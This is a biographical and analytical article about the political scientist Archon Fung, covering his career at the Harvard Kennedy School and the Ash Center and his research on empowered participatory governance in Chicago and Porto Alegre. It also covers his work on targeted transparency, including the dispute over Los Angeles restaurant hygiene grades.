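# Archon Fung: career, work on participatory democracy and transparency, and turn to AI

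## Education and career, from MIT to the Ash Center

Archon Fung (born 1968) is a political scientist at the Harvard Kennedy School, Harvard's graduate school of government and public policy. Most of his work is about how ordinary people can share in governing between elections and when requiring companies and governments to publish facts about themselves is useful. He has directed the school's Ash Center for Democratic Governance and Innovation since July 2022, and in recent years he has also written about AI and democracy.

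His work draws on two ideas that are easy to confuse, participatory democracy and deliberative democracy. Participatory democracy is the view that citizens should take a direct part in public decisions, beyond voting for representatives. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, for example, residents began meeting in 1989 to decide how to spend part of the city budget. Deliberative democracy is the view that public decisions should rest on reasons exchanged among the people bound by them, and not only on counted votes or bargaining. If neighbors are deciding whether to close their street to cars, a shopkeeper can take part simply by voting no. To deliberate, she has to give the others a reason they can weigh, such as her need for truck deliveries, listen to their reasons, and be open to changing her mind.

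Participation and reasoned discussion can exist without each other. Millions of people can vote in a referendum without having to explain their choice, while appeals court judges exchange reasons at length without involving the public. Fung wants both at once, which is harder because good discussion needs small groups and patience, while participation gets much of its authority from the number of people involved. He and the philosopher Joshua Cohen wrote about this tension in a 2004 article, "Radical Democracy".

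In *Experiments in Empowered Deliberative Democracy* (1999), Fung and the sociologist Erik Olin Wright argued that the institutions inherited from the nineteenth century, elected representatives plus expert bureaucracies, looked "increasingly ill-suited to the novel problems we face in the twenty-first century". Many people on the political right agreed that government was performing badly. Their usual remedy, as Fung and Wright described it in *Deepening Democracy* (2001), was for the state to do much less. Fung and Wright wanted to keep the state's ambitions and change how it made decisions, and they looked for places that had already tried this.

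### Physics, philosophy and fieldwork

Fung earned two bachelor's degrees, in physics and philosophy, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in June 1990. His *Curriculum Vitae* dates his doctorate in political science, also from MIT, to February 1999. In between, he was a teaching assistant for courses in social theory and the history of political thought. He also assisted with Cohen's undergraduate course on justice in 1993 and 1996, teaching a section and grading papers. The course covered utilitarianism, libertarianism, John Rawls's egalitarian liberalism and the communitarian replies to it.

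Cohen was one of the philosophers who developed the theory of deliberative democracy in the 1980s. MIT's library record lists him as the only advisor for Fung's dissertation, *Street level democracy* (1999). By then the two had edited a four-volume collection on constitutionalism, democracy and state power, and they were still writing together in the 2020s, about how people argue about politics online.

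The dissertation is long, with a bibliography that ends on page 560. According to its subtitle, it offers "a theory of popular pragmatic deliberation", roughly deliberation by ordinary people about practical problems, and an account of how this worked in Chicago's schools and police between 1988 and 1997. Fung took the theory from a philosopher's seminar but found his material elsewhere. He spent much of the late 1990s in applied jobs, two of them at once.

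From October 1996 to July 1997 he was on the research staff of Northwestern University's Institute for Policy Research, in a field team under the political scientist Wesley Skogan. The team was studying the Chicago Alternative Policing Strategy, a program in which police officers and residents were supposed to solve neighborhood problems together. Fung documented how they went about it in three South Side neighborhoods. He also wrote short practical pieces. Judging by their titles, one was about residents and police in Englewood cleaning up a nuisance building, and another told residents how to use a police general order to get a specific problem dealt with. In a third, he asked whether the city was about to take the community out of community policing. The pieces suggest that he wanted the program to work but had doubts about whether it would, which is useful context for the later scholarship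 on it.

Fung's second job, from June 1996 to June 1999, was as a senior associate at the Center on Wisconsin Strategy in Madison, where Joel Rogers of the University of Wisconsin was executive director. He did background research and institutional design for the Milwaukee Jobs Initiative, a seven-year project with money from the Annie E. Casey Foundation, a children's charity. The initiative aimed to move residents of inner-city Milwaukee into jobs that could support a family and to modernize the city's manufacturing. Fung and Scott Zdrazil wrote about it in a 2004 book chapter. With Rogers, Fung wrote on urban job creation in 1997 and later co-edited *Working Capital* (2001), a book about the power that workers' pension funds could give to labor.

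### The work with Charles Sabel

Fung's third subject in these years was regulation. With the legal scholars Charles Sabel and Bradley Karkkainen, he published *Beyond Backyard Environmentalism*, first as a magazine article in 1999 and then as a short book in 2000. With Sabel and Dara O'Rourke, who worked on environmental and labor policy, he then wrote "Ratcheting Labor Standards", a proposal that the World Bank published as a discussion paper in May 2000. The three also wrote a book for general readers, *Can We Put an End to Sweatshops?* (2001).

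Regulating pollution and sweatshops poses a problem similar to the one in Chicago's beat meetings. A central regulator that writes one detailed rule for every factory will often get it wrong, because it knows less about each site than the people there do. If it leaves the matter to them, it has no way to press those who do nothing. The proposal was to let firms and communities work out their own methods, provided they report results that outsiders can compare. The regulator then uses the best performers to show what is possible and raises what it demands of the rest. This is called "ratcheting" because the standard rises as people learn.

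Two ideas from this work reappear in Fung's later books. One is a division of labor in which local people decide and a center supports and checks them, which Fung found in Chicago and called "accountable autonomy". The other is using published, comparable facts to pressure organizations, the subject of *Full Disclosure* (2007), his book with Mary Graham and David Weil. In 2001, Fung and Wright thanked Cohen, Karkkainen, O'Rourke and Sabel as collaborators in an "ongoing endeavor to discover more democratic governance forms", so Fung, at least, saw the regulatory papers and the Chicago work as parts of one project.

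A neighborhood meeting gives residents a say in the decision itself, while a ranking of factories gives outsiders information. Whether that information helps anyone with less power than the factory owner depends on who reads the ranking and what they can do in response.

### Posts at the Kennedy School

Fung joined the Kennedy School as an assistant professor of public policy in July 1999, five months after finishing his doctorate. He became an associate professor in July 2004, the year his book about Chicago, *Empowered Participation*, came out, and a full professor in October 2007. In March 2009 he took up the Ford Foundation chair in democracy and citizenship. In 2016 he became the first Winthrop Laflin McCormack Professor of Citizenship and Self-Government, the post he still holds. According to Harvard Kennedy School's announcement, *Academic Dean Archon Fung to become first Winthrop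 Laflin McCormack Professor*, the journalist and philanthropist Win McCormack endowed the professorship to support work on improving democracy and civic engagement.

He has taught the required ethics course for new public policy students and, with O'Rourke and the linguist and political critic Noam Chomsky, a class called "Politics, Justice, and Social Change." Another of his courses covered cases of large-scale participation, including health care reform in Oregon, budgeting in Porto Alegre, and school governance in Chicago and Kentucky.

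Fung was academic dean from July 2014 to June 2018, and for half a year of that time he also ran the whole school. David Ellwood, dean since 2004, left at the end of June 2015, and Harvard's president, Drew Faust, named Fung acting dean from July 1. *Harvard Kennedy School appoints Dean Fung* (Harvard Magazine, 2015) called the choice perhaps a bit of a surprise after a search that had lasted most of the year. *Harvard Kennedy School Dean Douglas W Elmendorf* (Harvard Magazine, 2015) reported that the permanent dean, a macroeconomist who had just finished running the US Congressional Budget Office, could not start until January, which seems to be why Faust appointed an acting dean.

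*A message from Doug Elmendorf, Dean of Harvard Kennedy School* describes recruiting and keeping faculty as Fung's most important work as academic dean, and says Fung won many, though not all, of the competitions with other schools. From 2016 to 2018 Fung also co-chaired a university-wide task force on inclusion and belonging.

### The Ash Center

The Ash Center, part of the Kennedy School, supports research on democracy and government, brings in fellows from politics, public service and universities, and holds public events. According to its *About* page, the center grew out of two gifts. In 2001 the Ford Foundation gave the school a $50 million endowment for work on innovation in government, the largest single donation the school had received. Two years later Roy and Lila Ash endowed what was then the Ash Institute. Roy Ash had served in the cabinets of two US administrations and is best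 known for helping create the modern Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal spending. He thought scholars paid a great deal of attention to particular policies and too little to democracy itself, which he called "fragile and in need of real and constant hands-on care".

Fung, then a junior professor, was not one of the founders, though the institute soon published some of his early papers on disclosure. The center grew by taking in projects from elsewhere. The school's Asia programs joined in 2008. A training program for mayors and city officials began there in 2016 with $32 million from Bloomberg Philanthropies, and later became a separate center. A long-running project on the governance of American Indian nations arrived in 2019. Tony Saich, a scholar of Chinese politics, was the director for more than a dozen years during this period.

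In June 2022 Harvard Kennedy School announced that Fung, who already ran the center's democratic governance programs, would succeed Saich on July 1. Elmendorf presented the appointment as a response to the threats he saw facing democracies around the world. Saich continued to lead the center's institute for Asia.

The founding gifts gave priority to innovation and good practice in government. The center's stated mission is now to develop ideas and practices for "equal and inclusive, multiracial and multiethnic democracy and self-government", and most of its new work since 2022 fits that mission better than the earlier one. Two research groups joined in 2023. The Nonviolent Action Lab, led by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, collects evidence on protest movements and why they succeed or fail. The Allen Lab for Democracy Renovation, led by the political theorist Danielle Allen, develops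 new ways of governing. Fung leads a program called Reimagining Democracy. Its fellows have included Stephen Richer, a senior practice fellow who had shared responsibility for running elections in Maricopa County, Arizona, as county recorder.

Fung and Richer host a weekly podcast, *Terms of Engagement*, which is more topical than Fung's academic work. The Ash Center's list of episodes includes discussions of compulsory voting and of whether election officials should stand for election. After the November 2026 midterms, the hosts discussed what the Democrats would do with their control of Congress and what would become of the Republican Party.

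More recently, Fung and Weil have returned to the subject of *Full Disclosure* with the Program on Democracy and the Informed Public, which they direct. It studies why information about health, safety and civic rights so often fails to reach the people who need it. The Ash Center has set up the program for an initial three years, and its first topics are workplace rights, public health messages and election information. Fung remains the center's director in late 2026, according to its *Our Team* page, which also lists the fellows for the 2026–2027 academic year. The center also works on AI and democracy.

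### Common Cause and Participedia

Outside Harvard, Fung sits on the board of Common Cause, an American advocacy group that campaigns on voting rights, money in politics and government ethics. His curriculum vitae dates the seat from 2014, while other biographies give 2015. Harvard Kennedy School, which publishes its professors' outside activities so that readers can judge possible conflicts of interest, lists the board seat and consulting work for Apple. The board seat is relevant to his work on elections, because Common Cause takes positions on them, and the consulting is relevant to his work on technology companies, though neither discredits his arguments. Fung has defended working closely with practitioners as the best way he knows to see public problems as they do.

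Fung founded Participedia with the political theorist Mark Warren of the University of British Columbia and launched it in 2009 to help researchers compare experiments in citizen participation. These experiments are scattered across the world and mostly local. Scholars tend to study them one at a time, as Fung had done in Chicago, but they cannot tell from one city which features of a design made the difference and which were peculiar to the place. The Commonwealth Fund's *Archon Fung* describes Participedia as an open-source repository of participatory governance efforts around the world. Anyone can add to the online database by describing a case, such as a citizens' assembly or a budgeting process, or a method that organizers use in many places.

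Crowdsourcing gives Participedia far more cases than any research team could visit. But people submit only the cases they care enough to write up, and those people are perhaps often the organizers themselves, so a meeting that nobody attended is less likely to appear than one that went well. The database is good for finding out what people have tried. It is a much weaker guide to how often participation works, or whether it would have worked without unusual effort from the people running it, and researchers still have to rely mostly on detailed studies of single places to answer those questions.

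## Giving citizens real power: Chicago and the work with Erik Olin Wright

Fung's book *Empowered Participation* (2004) is about two reforms that gave Chicago residents a role in running their schools and policing their neighborhoods. The school reform came out of a public fight. In 1987 the US education secretary, William Bennett, called the city's schools the worst in the nation, and a teachers' strike delayed the start of classes by four weeks. Parents' groups, civic reformers and business leaders blamed the school board and the teachers' union. They took their case to the state legislature and got almost everything they wanted in a 1988 law. Police officials, the mayor's office and a citywide community group worked out the police reform more quietly among themselves. They tried it in five of the city's 25 police districts from 1993 and extended it to the whole city in 1995.

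The 1988 law gave each of some 540 public schools a local school council. Each council has six parents, two other residents, two teachers and the principal, plus a nonvoting student in high schools, and elections take place every two years. A council could hire and fire the principal, approve the budget, control the school's state money for disadvantaged pupils, and adopt a three-year improvement plan. Fung (2001) describes these powers in *Accountable Autonomy*, an article that set out much of the book's argument.

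Chicago had 279 police beats, each covered by one team of officers. Under the police reform, the officers in each beat held a monthly meeting that any resident could attend. The group listed the beat's crime and safety problems, picked two or three as priorities, and worked out their causes. It then divided up the work. For example, police might get a search warrant while residents went to see a landlord. At later meetings the group checked whether the plan was working. The police reform had no elected councils, and residents had less power over officers than parents had over a principal. Fung and Wright pointed out that publicity and discussion might not be enough to make officers carry out what the meeting had agreed.

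### Traxton Beat

One of Fung's cases is a South Side beat he calls Traxton, where railroad tracks separated wealthy, mostly white professionals to the west from lower-middle-class African Americans to the east. Residents west of the tracks complained of noise, loitering and the occasional burglary, while those to the east faced armed robberies, gunfire and a drug house. In one year, three people were shot dead within a block of that house.

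In 1996 the resident who chaired the meetings took problems in whatever order people raised them. The educated west-siders did most of the talking, and the group spent its time on an abandoned building, street peddlers, slow responses to emergency calls, and the late-night customers of a pancake house. Police dealt with most of these, but the east side's problems, which were often far more serious, mostly went unresolved.

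The next year the group elected a new chair, whom Fung calls Emily Crenshaw. She had been a trainer for the Chicago Alliance for Neighborhood Safety, the community group that helped design the police reform, and she ran the meetings by the official method. Everyone first had to help list all the problems. The west-siders repeated their old complaints, but east-siders raised problems they had never mentioned before. The group then had to rank the problems and give reasons for the ranking. People from both sides of the tracks quickly agreed that the drug house came first. The short list also included robberies and burglaries on an east-side shopping street and burglaries of west-side homes.

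Residents watched the house, police searched it and made arrests, and neighbors testified in court, which helped send some offenders to jail. Residents reported much less crime there afterward, and shopkeepers said thefts had fallen. The home burglaries continued, although police caught one serial burglar. These reports come from people who had worked on the plan, and violent crime was falling all over Chicago at the time, so they are weak evidence that the plan reduced crime. They are better evidence about the meeting, where the same two groups of neighbors, with the same inequalities between them, set very different priorities once someone changed the procedure.

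### Why the center still matters

Traxton would probably have kept discussing the pancake house if Crenshaw had not run for the chair. The case illustrates Fung's objection to plain decentralization. A city that simply hands power to neighborhoods can expect better-off or better-connected residents to take over some local bodies, old quarrels to paralyze others, and some to lack the skills for the job. Under accountable autonomy, the central office stops issuing detailed orders and trains the local groups, checks on them, and steps in when they fail.

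Training came first. Under a $2.9 million contract, the Alliance sent teams of organizers, civilian trainers and experienced officers into the beats for three or four months at a time. Organizers estimated that they taught about 12,000 residents and several hundred officers in two years. Police and residents took the same course because neither had done this kind of work before. Training for school council members was patchy until a 1995 law required 18 hours on subjects such as budgets and choosing a principal.

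The center could also change rules that local groups had no power to change. Dozens of beats had separately learned to deal with drug houses by reasoning with the landlord and, if that failed, building a case for housing court. City officials noticed, and a 1996 ordinance made owners responsible for watching for illegal activity on their property. The city's law department also began sending lawyers to beat meetings in some districts.

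Monitoring was patchier. Schools and beats had to file written plans, and supervisors sent back incomplete ones, but this check revealed little about how a group had reached its decisions. For schools, the main warning sign was low test scores. From 1996 the school system put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached national norms in reading. It put 109 schools on probation that year, including one that Fung calls Central Elementary, in a very poor neighborhood. Parents, teachers and the principal there had long been feuding, and three classrooms were unusable because nobody had repaired the water damage.

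Central's staff and parents expected the intervention team to take away their powers. Instead, the team reviewed the school, made recommendations the council could reject, and helped council members talk to one another. Six months later, the council had agreed on a repair and equipment plan and voted unanimously to renew the contract of the principal, who had been at the center of the quarrels.

Central's reading figure was 14.6 percent. With slightly better scores and the same feuds, it would have received no help. Fung concedes that both rescues owed as much to luck as to design, and that neither department had a formal system for complaints about local bodies that had broken down. Neither department had found a systematic way to spread good ideas from one neighborhood to another. Accountable autonomy describes what Chicago was partly doing and what Fung thought it should do more of.

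### Who turned up

A program that relies on evening meetings might easily end up serving those with the most time and education. To find out whether this happened, Fung combined citywide records with close studies of individual schools and beats. Between 5,000 and 6,000 residents went to beat meetings in an average month, or about 17 to 21 per meeting, which is less than 1 percent of the 4,000 to 6,000 adults in each beat. Fung thinks this is enough, since 20 people can solve a problem together and 100 cannot. He also cites a survey in which 14 percent of Chicagoans said they had attended at least one meeting in 1997, but this is hard to reconcile with the attendance records. The records imply at most about 72,000 attendances a year, counting regulars every time, while 14 percent of the adults in those beats would be more than 150,000 people. Respondents may have been remembering other meetings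 or overstating their attendance.

Poor areas took part more than richer ones in Chicago's beat meetings, the reverse of the pattern in most forms of political participation. Fung compared 270 beats and found that the rate of crimes against people was the best predictor of attendance. Forty more such crimes per 1,000 residents was associated with about four more people at a meeting in a medium-sized beat. Once he allowed for crime and other differences between beats, income had no clear effect. Poor neighborhoods therefore seem to have turned out because they had more crime, and there is no reason to expect the same high turnout for a program about something that worries them less.

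The schools fit this reading. The number of candidates fell from 16,576 in the first council elections in 1989 to 8,142 in 1991 and 7,117 in 1998. By then more than half the seats were uncontested, though few were empty. In the 1996 elections, turnout among parents was about 4.5 percentage points lower in schools where the share of low-income pupils was 25 points higher. Poorer people usually vote less in American elections too, and the gap there is larger.

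Within each neighborhood, better-off residents did take part more. Homeowners and English speakers were more likely than their neighbors to attend beat meetings. Thirty-one percent of school council members had a college degree, compared with 19 percent of adults in the city. The figures therefore contradict the worry that participation will leave poor areas behind, but confirm the worry that the people who speak for a poor area will be its more comfortable residents.

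It is harder to say whether the reforms made schools better and streets safer. Researchers at the Consortium on Chicago School Research measured how much pupils learned in a year, which accounts for what they knew at the start, and found that most of the city's elementary schools had improved. Murders fell by 24 percent between 1994 and 1998, but crime also fell in New York, which had taken a very different approach to policing. Fung thought the Chicago approach perhaps produced results no worse than the alternatives did, and that its main attraction for the time being was democratic.

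### Empowered participatory governance

With Wright, Fung argued that Chicago was one example of a broader model, in which institutions let ordinary people deliberate about practical problems and give their conclusions state authority. They first called this model "empowered deliberative democracy" and then, in the 2003 book *Deepening Democracy*, "empowered participatory governance". They gave it three principles. It deals with concrete problems, such as an unsafe street. It involves the people the problem affects, along with the officials closest to it. These people settle on solutions by deliberating. They may still vote at the end, but each is supposed to vote for the most reasonable option, not simply the one that suits them best.

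The design has three corresponding features. The state hands real decisions to local bodies. A central authority connects those bodies, supports them and holds them to account, as in Chicago. The reform changes government institutions themselves, so citizens do not have to campaign from outside each time they want something done.

All this depends on a rough balance of power among participants. Someone who can get their way by other means has little reason to sit through a discussion. Fung and Wright asked only for enough balance to make cooperation more attractive than domination or walking out, not for full equality. They thought this balance could come from historical accident, from strong outside organizations such as unions, or from the design itself, as when parents gain the power to fire a principal.

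Their most ambitious example is the participatory budget of Porto Alegre, a city of about 1.3 million people where politicians had long used public money to reward supporters. The Workers' Party and its allies won the city government in 1988 and opened the budget to residents. Each March, assemblies in the city's 16 regions reviewed what the government had done with the previous year's budget and elected delegates. The delegates spent three months working out what their region needed most, such as sewers or day care, and brought a list to a second assembly for a vote. Each region then sent two people to a citywide council, which also included members from assemblies on citywide themes, the municipal workers' union, the union of neighborhood associations, and the city administration. The council put together a single budget by the end of September. The mayor could veto it, and the council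 could override the veto by a two-thirds vote. City officials estimated that about 100,000 people, or 8 percent of adults, took part in the local stages in 1996.

This fits the model well. Residents decided about paving and drains, the regional assemblies fed into a central body that had to keep spending within the money available, and the result was the actual city budget. The other cases in the 2003 book are village planning in the Indian states of Kerala and West Bengal, and US habitat conservation plans, in which landowners, environmentalists and officials negotiate how to allow building without wiping out an endangered species. The 2001 article also included a partnership of unions and employers that trained industrial workers in Milwaukee.

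### Do the strong take over?

Fung and Wright's *Deepening Democracy* includes replies from several critics, and the most serious ones concern power. In her chapter, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge worried about the rule that people should argue for the common good, because powerful groups often get to define it. A poor resident who has learned that it is selfish to say "my street needs this" may say nothing. Mansbridge wanted self-interest, open conflict and even anger to count as legitimate parts of deliberation. She also asked what the trainers were teaching, since a course in cooperation might help timid people speak but might also teach them to stop making demands.

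In their chapter, Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers thought this misunderstood deliberation. In their view, "this would help me" is useful information, because a group cannot find a fair solution without knowing what people need, but it isn't enough to justify a decision. They also saw no sign in the case studies that poor participants were reluctant to speak up for themselves. The Traxton case suggests that both sides have a point. The east-siders did stay silent for a time, as Mansbridge would fear, and it helped to let everyone name their own problem before anyone had to defend it as a priority for the whole beat.

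Cohen and Rogers's deeper objection was that the powerful will submit to reasoned argument only if they lack a better option, and a firm that can move its factory elsewhere has one. They thought Fung and Wright had blurred an important difference between their cases. In Chicago, they argued, police and residents mostly needed to share information, so there was no fundamental conflict for discussion to overcome. In Porto Alegre and Kerala, left-wing parties had set out to shift power toward the poor, and this may have produced most of the results. Poorer districts of Porto Alegre did get more public investment, but perhaps any city run by the Workers' Party would have done the same without the assemblies. Nobody could tell, because Fung and Wright had picked cases that illustrated their model and had not compared them with similar places that lacked it.

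This last criticism seems right to me as far as the 2003 evidence goes.

The claim about Chicago is less convincing. Police time in Traxton was scarce, so the hours officers spent on the drug house left less time for west-side complaints, but the west-siders still gave up very little. A discussion that persuades comfortable people to put a shooting ahead of a noisy restaurant might not persuade them to pay higher taxes.

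Fung and Wright's answer was countervailing power, meaning organized strength that lets weaker groups bargain or deliberate with stronger ones on fairer terms. The idea began as a separate paper by Fung. They accepted that good design would not neutralize large inequalities, and argued that this was as true in Chicago as in Porto Alegre. Without a parents' organization or an environmental group to push back, participation could become a show of consultation over decisions that officials or businesses had already made.

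They also explained why existing pressure groups might not supply that power. A national organization that is good at lobbying and lawsuits often has few people who can meet with a school principal every month, and it may hold its members together by describing the other side as the enemy. In Quincy, California, about 20 local environmentalists, timber businessmen and officials agreed on a plan for 2.5 million acres of forest. National environmental groups fought it, partly because they feared industry would dominate such talks in other towns that had no organized environmentalists. Fung and Wright thought local groups, political parties and national organizations with strong local branches were more likely sources of that power.

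The reply is persuasive, but it weakens the original theory. In the 2001 version, institutional design was one of the main ways to balance power. By 2003, Fung and Wright were saying that the balance usually has to come from outside, and that no rule, however clever, can guarantee it. Chicago illustrates the problem. The city's central authority was supposed to protect weak participants, but in 1997 the city ended the Alliance's training contract and took the work in-house, which removed some of those participants' strongest allies. Fung and Wright thought beat meetings had probably suffered, because community organizers were harder for police to intimidate than ordinary residents were.

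Fung's later study of Minneapolis supports the same conclusion. The city's Neighborhood Revitalization Program gave neighborhood associations public money to spend on plans they drew up themselves. In *Empowered Participation in Minneapolis* (2006), Fung and Elena Fagotto found that homeowners had an outsized role in the associations and that much of the money went to housing programs that favored them over renters. The contrast with Chicago makes sense if people participate to get what a program offers, since help with crime would attract people from dangerous areas and money for home improvements would attract homeowners.

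### What became of the experiments

Chicago's local school councils still exist, and most still choose their schools' principals, although the city's many charter schools are not required to have one. The community policing program behind the beat meetings lost money and staff, and in 2016 a task force appointed by Mayor Rahm Emanuel reported that years of neglect had badly damaged it. Chicago has since added a three-member council for each police district, elected by voters in 2023.

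The Workers' Party lost control of Porto Alegre's city government in the 2004 election. Its successors kept the participatory budget but gave it less weight, and the city suspended the process in 2017. By then, participatory budgeting had spread to cities around the world, often with much smaller sums to allocate. The decline in Porto Alegre fits Cohen and Rogers's suspicion that the party mattered more than the meetings. But Fung and Wright had also warned that such a system would be easy to overturn without political backing, so the decline does not settle their disagreement with Cohen and Rogers.

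### Three design questions

In "Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance" (2006), Fung argued that there is no one right form of public participation, and that designers should ask who takes part, how participants communicate and make decisions, and how much authority they have. Organizers can open a meeting to anyone, recruit people who would otherwise stay away, or choose participants by lot. Participants may only listen, or they may state their preferences, bargain or deliberate. Their conclusions may inform the public, advise officials, or bind them.

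Separating the questions makes it easier to see what went wrong in a particular case. Traxton's meetings were open to both sides of the tracks in 1996, and they had the same authority then as in 1997. The problem was how people talked and made decisions, which a better chair could fix. In Minneapolis, the associations had plenty of authority, and the problem was who attended. Better discussion among homeowners would not have brought in more renters, but recruiting them or filling some seats by lot might have.

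## When disclosure works: Full Disclosure and the later tests

Few residents went to Chicago's beat meetings, which took up an evening. Looking at a hygiene grade in a restaurant window takes a second, and if a bad grade leads enough diners to eat elsewhere, the owner has to clean the kitchen or lose money. Much of Fung's work on transparency is about how often ordinary people can influence an organization with this little effort.

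In the early 2000s Fung, the economist David Weil and the lawyer Mary Graham began meeting every couple of weeks at the Kennedy School. They wanted to know why some laws that force organizations to publish facts change behavior and others do not. Their meetings grew into the Transparency Policy Project, which the three direct. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) say they started as skeptics and became pragmatists, because some of the laws they studied were costly failures and others clearly worked.

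### Targeted transparency

*Full Disclosure* is about targeted transparency, which means rules that make organizations, mostly companies, disclose specific facts in a standard form so that people can make better choices and so reduce a specific harm. Legislators decide in advance which facts matter and why. Freedom of information laws have a broader purpose, since they let citizens look for whatever they want in government documents in order to hold officials to account. Targeted transparency also differs from a warning, such as a notice to fasten seat belts, where the government has already weighed the evidence and gives an instruction.

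Car safety is one of the book's main examples. By 2000, many people had died when Firestone tires failed and top-heavy sport utility vehicles rolled over. The final count was 271. Congress could not agree on a rollover safety standard, so it required a rating of one to five stars for each new model. In 2001, thirty models got one or two stars and only one got four. By 2005, one model got two stars and twenty-four got four. Fung and his colleagues count this as a success, but the comparison is rough because regulators changed the test in 2004, and publicity about the deaths might have changed what people bought even without the stars.

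The main example of failed disclosure in *Full Disclosure* is drinking water. In 1993 a microbe in Milwaukee's water supply made about 400,000 people ill, and three years later Congress ordered water authorities to report contaminants to their customers. The reports were full of technical terms, could be a year out of date, and gave people no easy way to compare towns. In Washington, D.C., customers received reports that their water was safe while officials knew that some of it contained lead.

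### The action cycle

Fung and colleagues explained such differences with what they called the action cycle. People must use the disclosed information in their decisions, and the organizations that disclose it must notice this response and change their conduct. Their clearest example was Los Angeles County, which began posting grades of A, B or C in restaurant windows in 1998. Inspectors had long checked for problems such as rodent droppings and unsafe food temperatures, but few diners saw the results.

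First, a diner has to see the grade and understand it. Anyone who has been to school knows what a C means, and the card hangs where people decide whether to go in. By contrast, employers must provide safety sheets for workplace chemicals, but in one study workers understood only about 60 percent of the contents.

The diner also needs a reason to care and another place to eat. A bad grade matters less in a town with one restaurant. Even workers who understand a safety sheet may be unable to change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different chemical.

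The owner then has to notice that customers are leaving and work out why, which is fairly easy when a C grade is posted in the window. A hospital that loses patients after publishing its death rates cannot easily tell whether they left because of the figures or because they changed insurers.

An owner who understands the problem may still respond in the wrong way. Fung and colleagues found evidence that some companies cut their reported pollution by changing how they estimated it, and noted the concern that surgeons might avoid the sickest patients to protect their published results.

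Finally, the change has to reduce the harm the law was meant to address. Suppose shoppers read nutrition labels and switch to cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat. The labels have changed what people buy without making anyone healthier. Fung and his colleagues would say the policy had effects but was not effective.

### Eighteen policies

Full Disclosure compares fifteen American policies and three international ones. Fung and colleagues chose policies that had been running for some time, dealt with important problems in different fields, and had already been carefully studied. They then drew on hundreds of studies and interviewed policymakers, scholars, and people who disclosed or used the information. They acknowledged that this was not a random sample. The sample probably underrepresents minor rules that nobody evaluated, so it cannot show what share of all disclosure laws work.

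Fung and his colleagues, joined by Elena Fagotto, took eight American policies with especially good evidence and rated how far the information had become part of the routine decisions of those who disclosed it and those who used it.

| What organizations disclose | Use in users' decisions | Influence of users' responses on disclosers |
|---|---|---|
| Company finances | High, mostly through analysts and brokers | High |
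| Restaurant hygiene grades | High | High |
| Mortgage lending by race, sex, income and area | Moderate to high, through community groups | Low day to day, high during bank mergers |
| Nutrition in packaged food | High for some shoppers, low for others | Moderate |
| Factories' toxic releases | Low | Low to moderate |
| Workplace chemicals | Low for workers, moderate for companies choosing suppliers | Low to moderate |
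| Death rates in heart surgery | Low | Low to moderate |
| Plant closings and mass layoffs | Low | Low |

A high rating means that people on both sides paid attention, not necessarily that the harm fell. Company accounts score well because investors study them and executives watch the share price, yet Enron and WorldCom still hid huge losses. Plant-closing notices score badly because the law requires them only 60 days ahead, and by then the company has usually decided. The five-color terrorism alert introduced in 2002, which is not one of the eight, failed because it gave people little information about the threat or how to respond.

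The mortgage case shows that disclosure can work even if most people ignore it. Few borrowers looked up a bank's lending record, but community groups and regulators did, and they found strong evidence of racial discrimination. The groups then pressed banks to lend more to disadvantaged customers. They had the most influence when a bank wanted to merge and had to show that it was meeting its community lending obligations.

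Fung and colleagues concluded from the comparison that disclosure works under two main conditions: its designers start with the people who will use the information and how they already make decisions, and the rules keep improving as companies find loopholes. The second condition is hard to meet because companies have money at stake and can lobby, while users are scattered. The rules that grew stronger usually had organized groups speaking for users and at least some companies that gained from disclosure, such as makers of healthier food. Scandals also helped strengthen rules. Fung makes a similar argument about countervailing power in participatory democracy, where a well-designed procedure can also decay if no organized group defends it.

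A simple grade also has limits. Nearly all diners want a clean kitchen, but people want different things from a health insurer, as Phillip Leslie, one of the economists who first studied the Los Angeles grades, pointed out in an account by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). Some want the cheapest plan and others the best care, so a single grade would not mean the same thing to everyone.

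### What is left of the Los Angeles example

The evidence that the grades worked came mainly from Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Before the grades, only about a quarter of the county's restaurants were clean enough to have earned an A. Afterward, inspection scores rose by about 5 percent, and an A brought in roughly 5 percent more revenue. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20 percent relative to the rest of California. Jin and Leslie also found that diners moving to cleaner restaurants did not fully explain the health improvement, which suggested that restaurants had improved their hygiene.

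The hospital finding was influential. Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that officials or commentators had cited the hospital finding in 61 percent of the debates the study identified. The researchers had believed it themselves, and planned to use hospital admissions to measure the results of a randomized trial of grades in Seattle and the surrounding county. But so few people are hospitalized with food-related illness, and the number varies so much, that even a 20 percent fall would have been hard to detect. They re-examined the Los Angeles case to find out why a fall had been visible there.

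Jin and Leslie had used data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues used hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and separate reports of illness, and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began. Health officials linked the outbreak to contaminated eggs. It peaked around 1994, so the original data captured only its decline. In 1998, the first year of grades, reported salmonella cases per person fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles and by 41 percent in neighboring Orange County, which had no grades.

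Ho and colleagues then applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties, treating them as if they had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy, but the method found an effect of about the same size. Jin and Leslie had also used other digestive disorders as an additional comparison, and their model wrongly assumed that, outside Los Angeles, these followed the same trend as food-related illness. One was rising while the other fell. When Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, the original model gave a drop in food-related admissions of about 24 percent. Allowing the two trends to differ changed this to a rise of about 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero.

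In a reply defending their result, Jin and Leslie (2019) still found a clear decline compared with central and northern California, but agreed that it was not statistically significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that adding just two earlier years of data removed the evidence of any effect. Their argument seems stronger to me, because benefits spreading from Los Angeles cannot easily explain why illness began falling before 1998 or why it then fell faster in Orange County.

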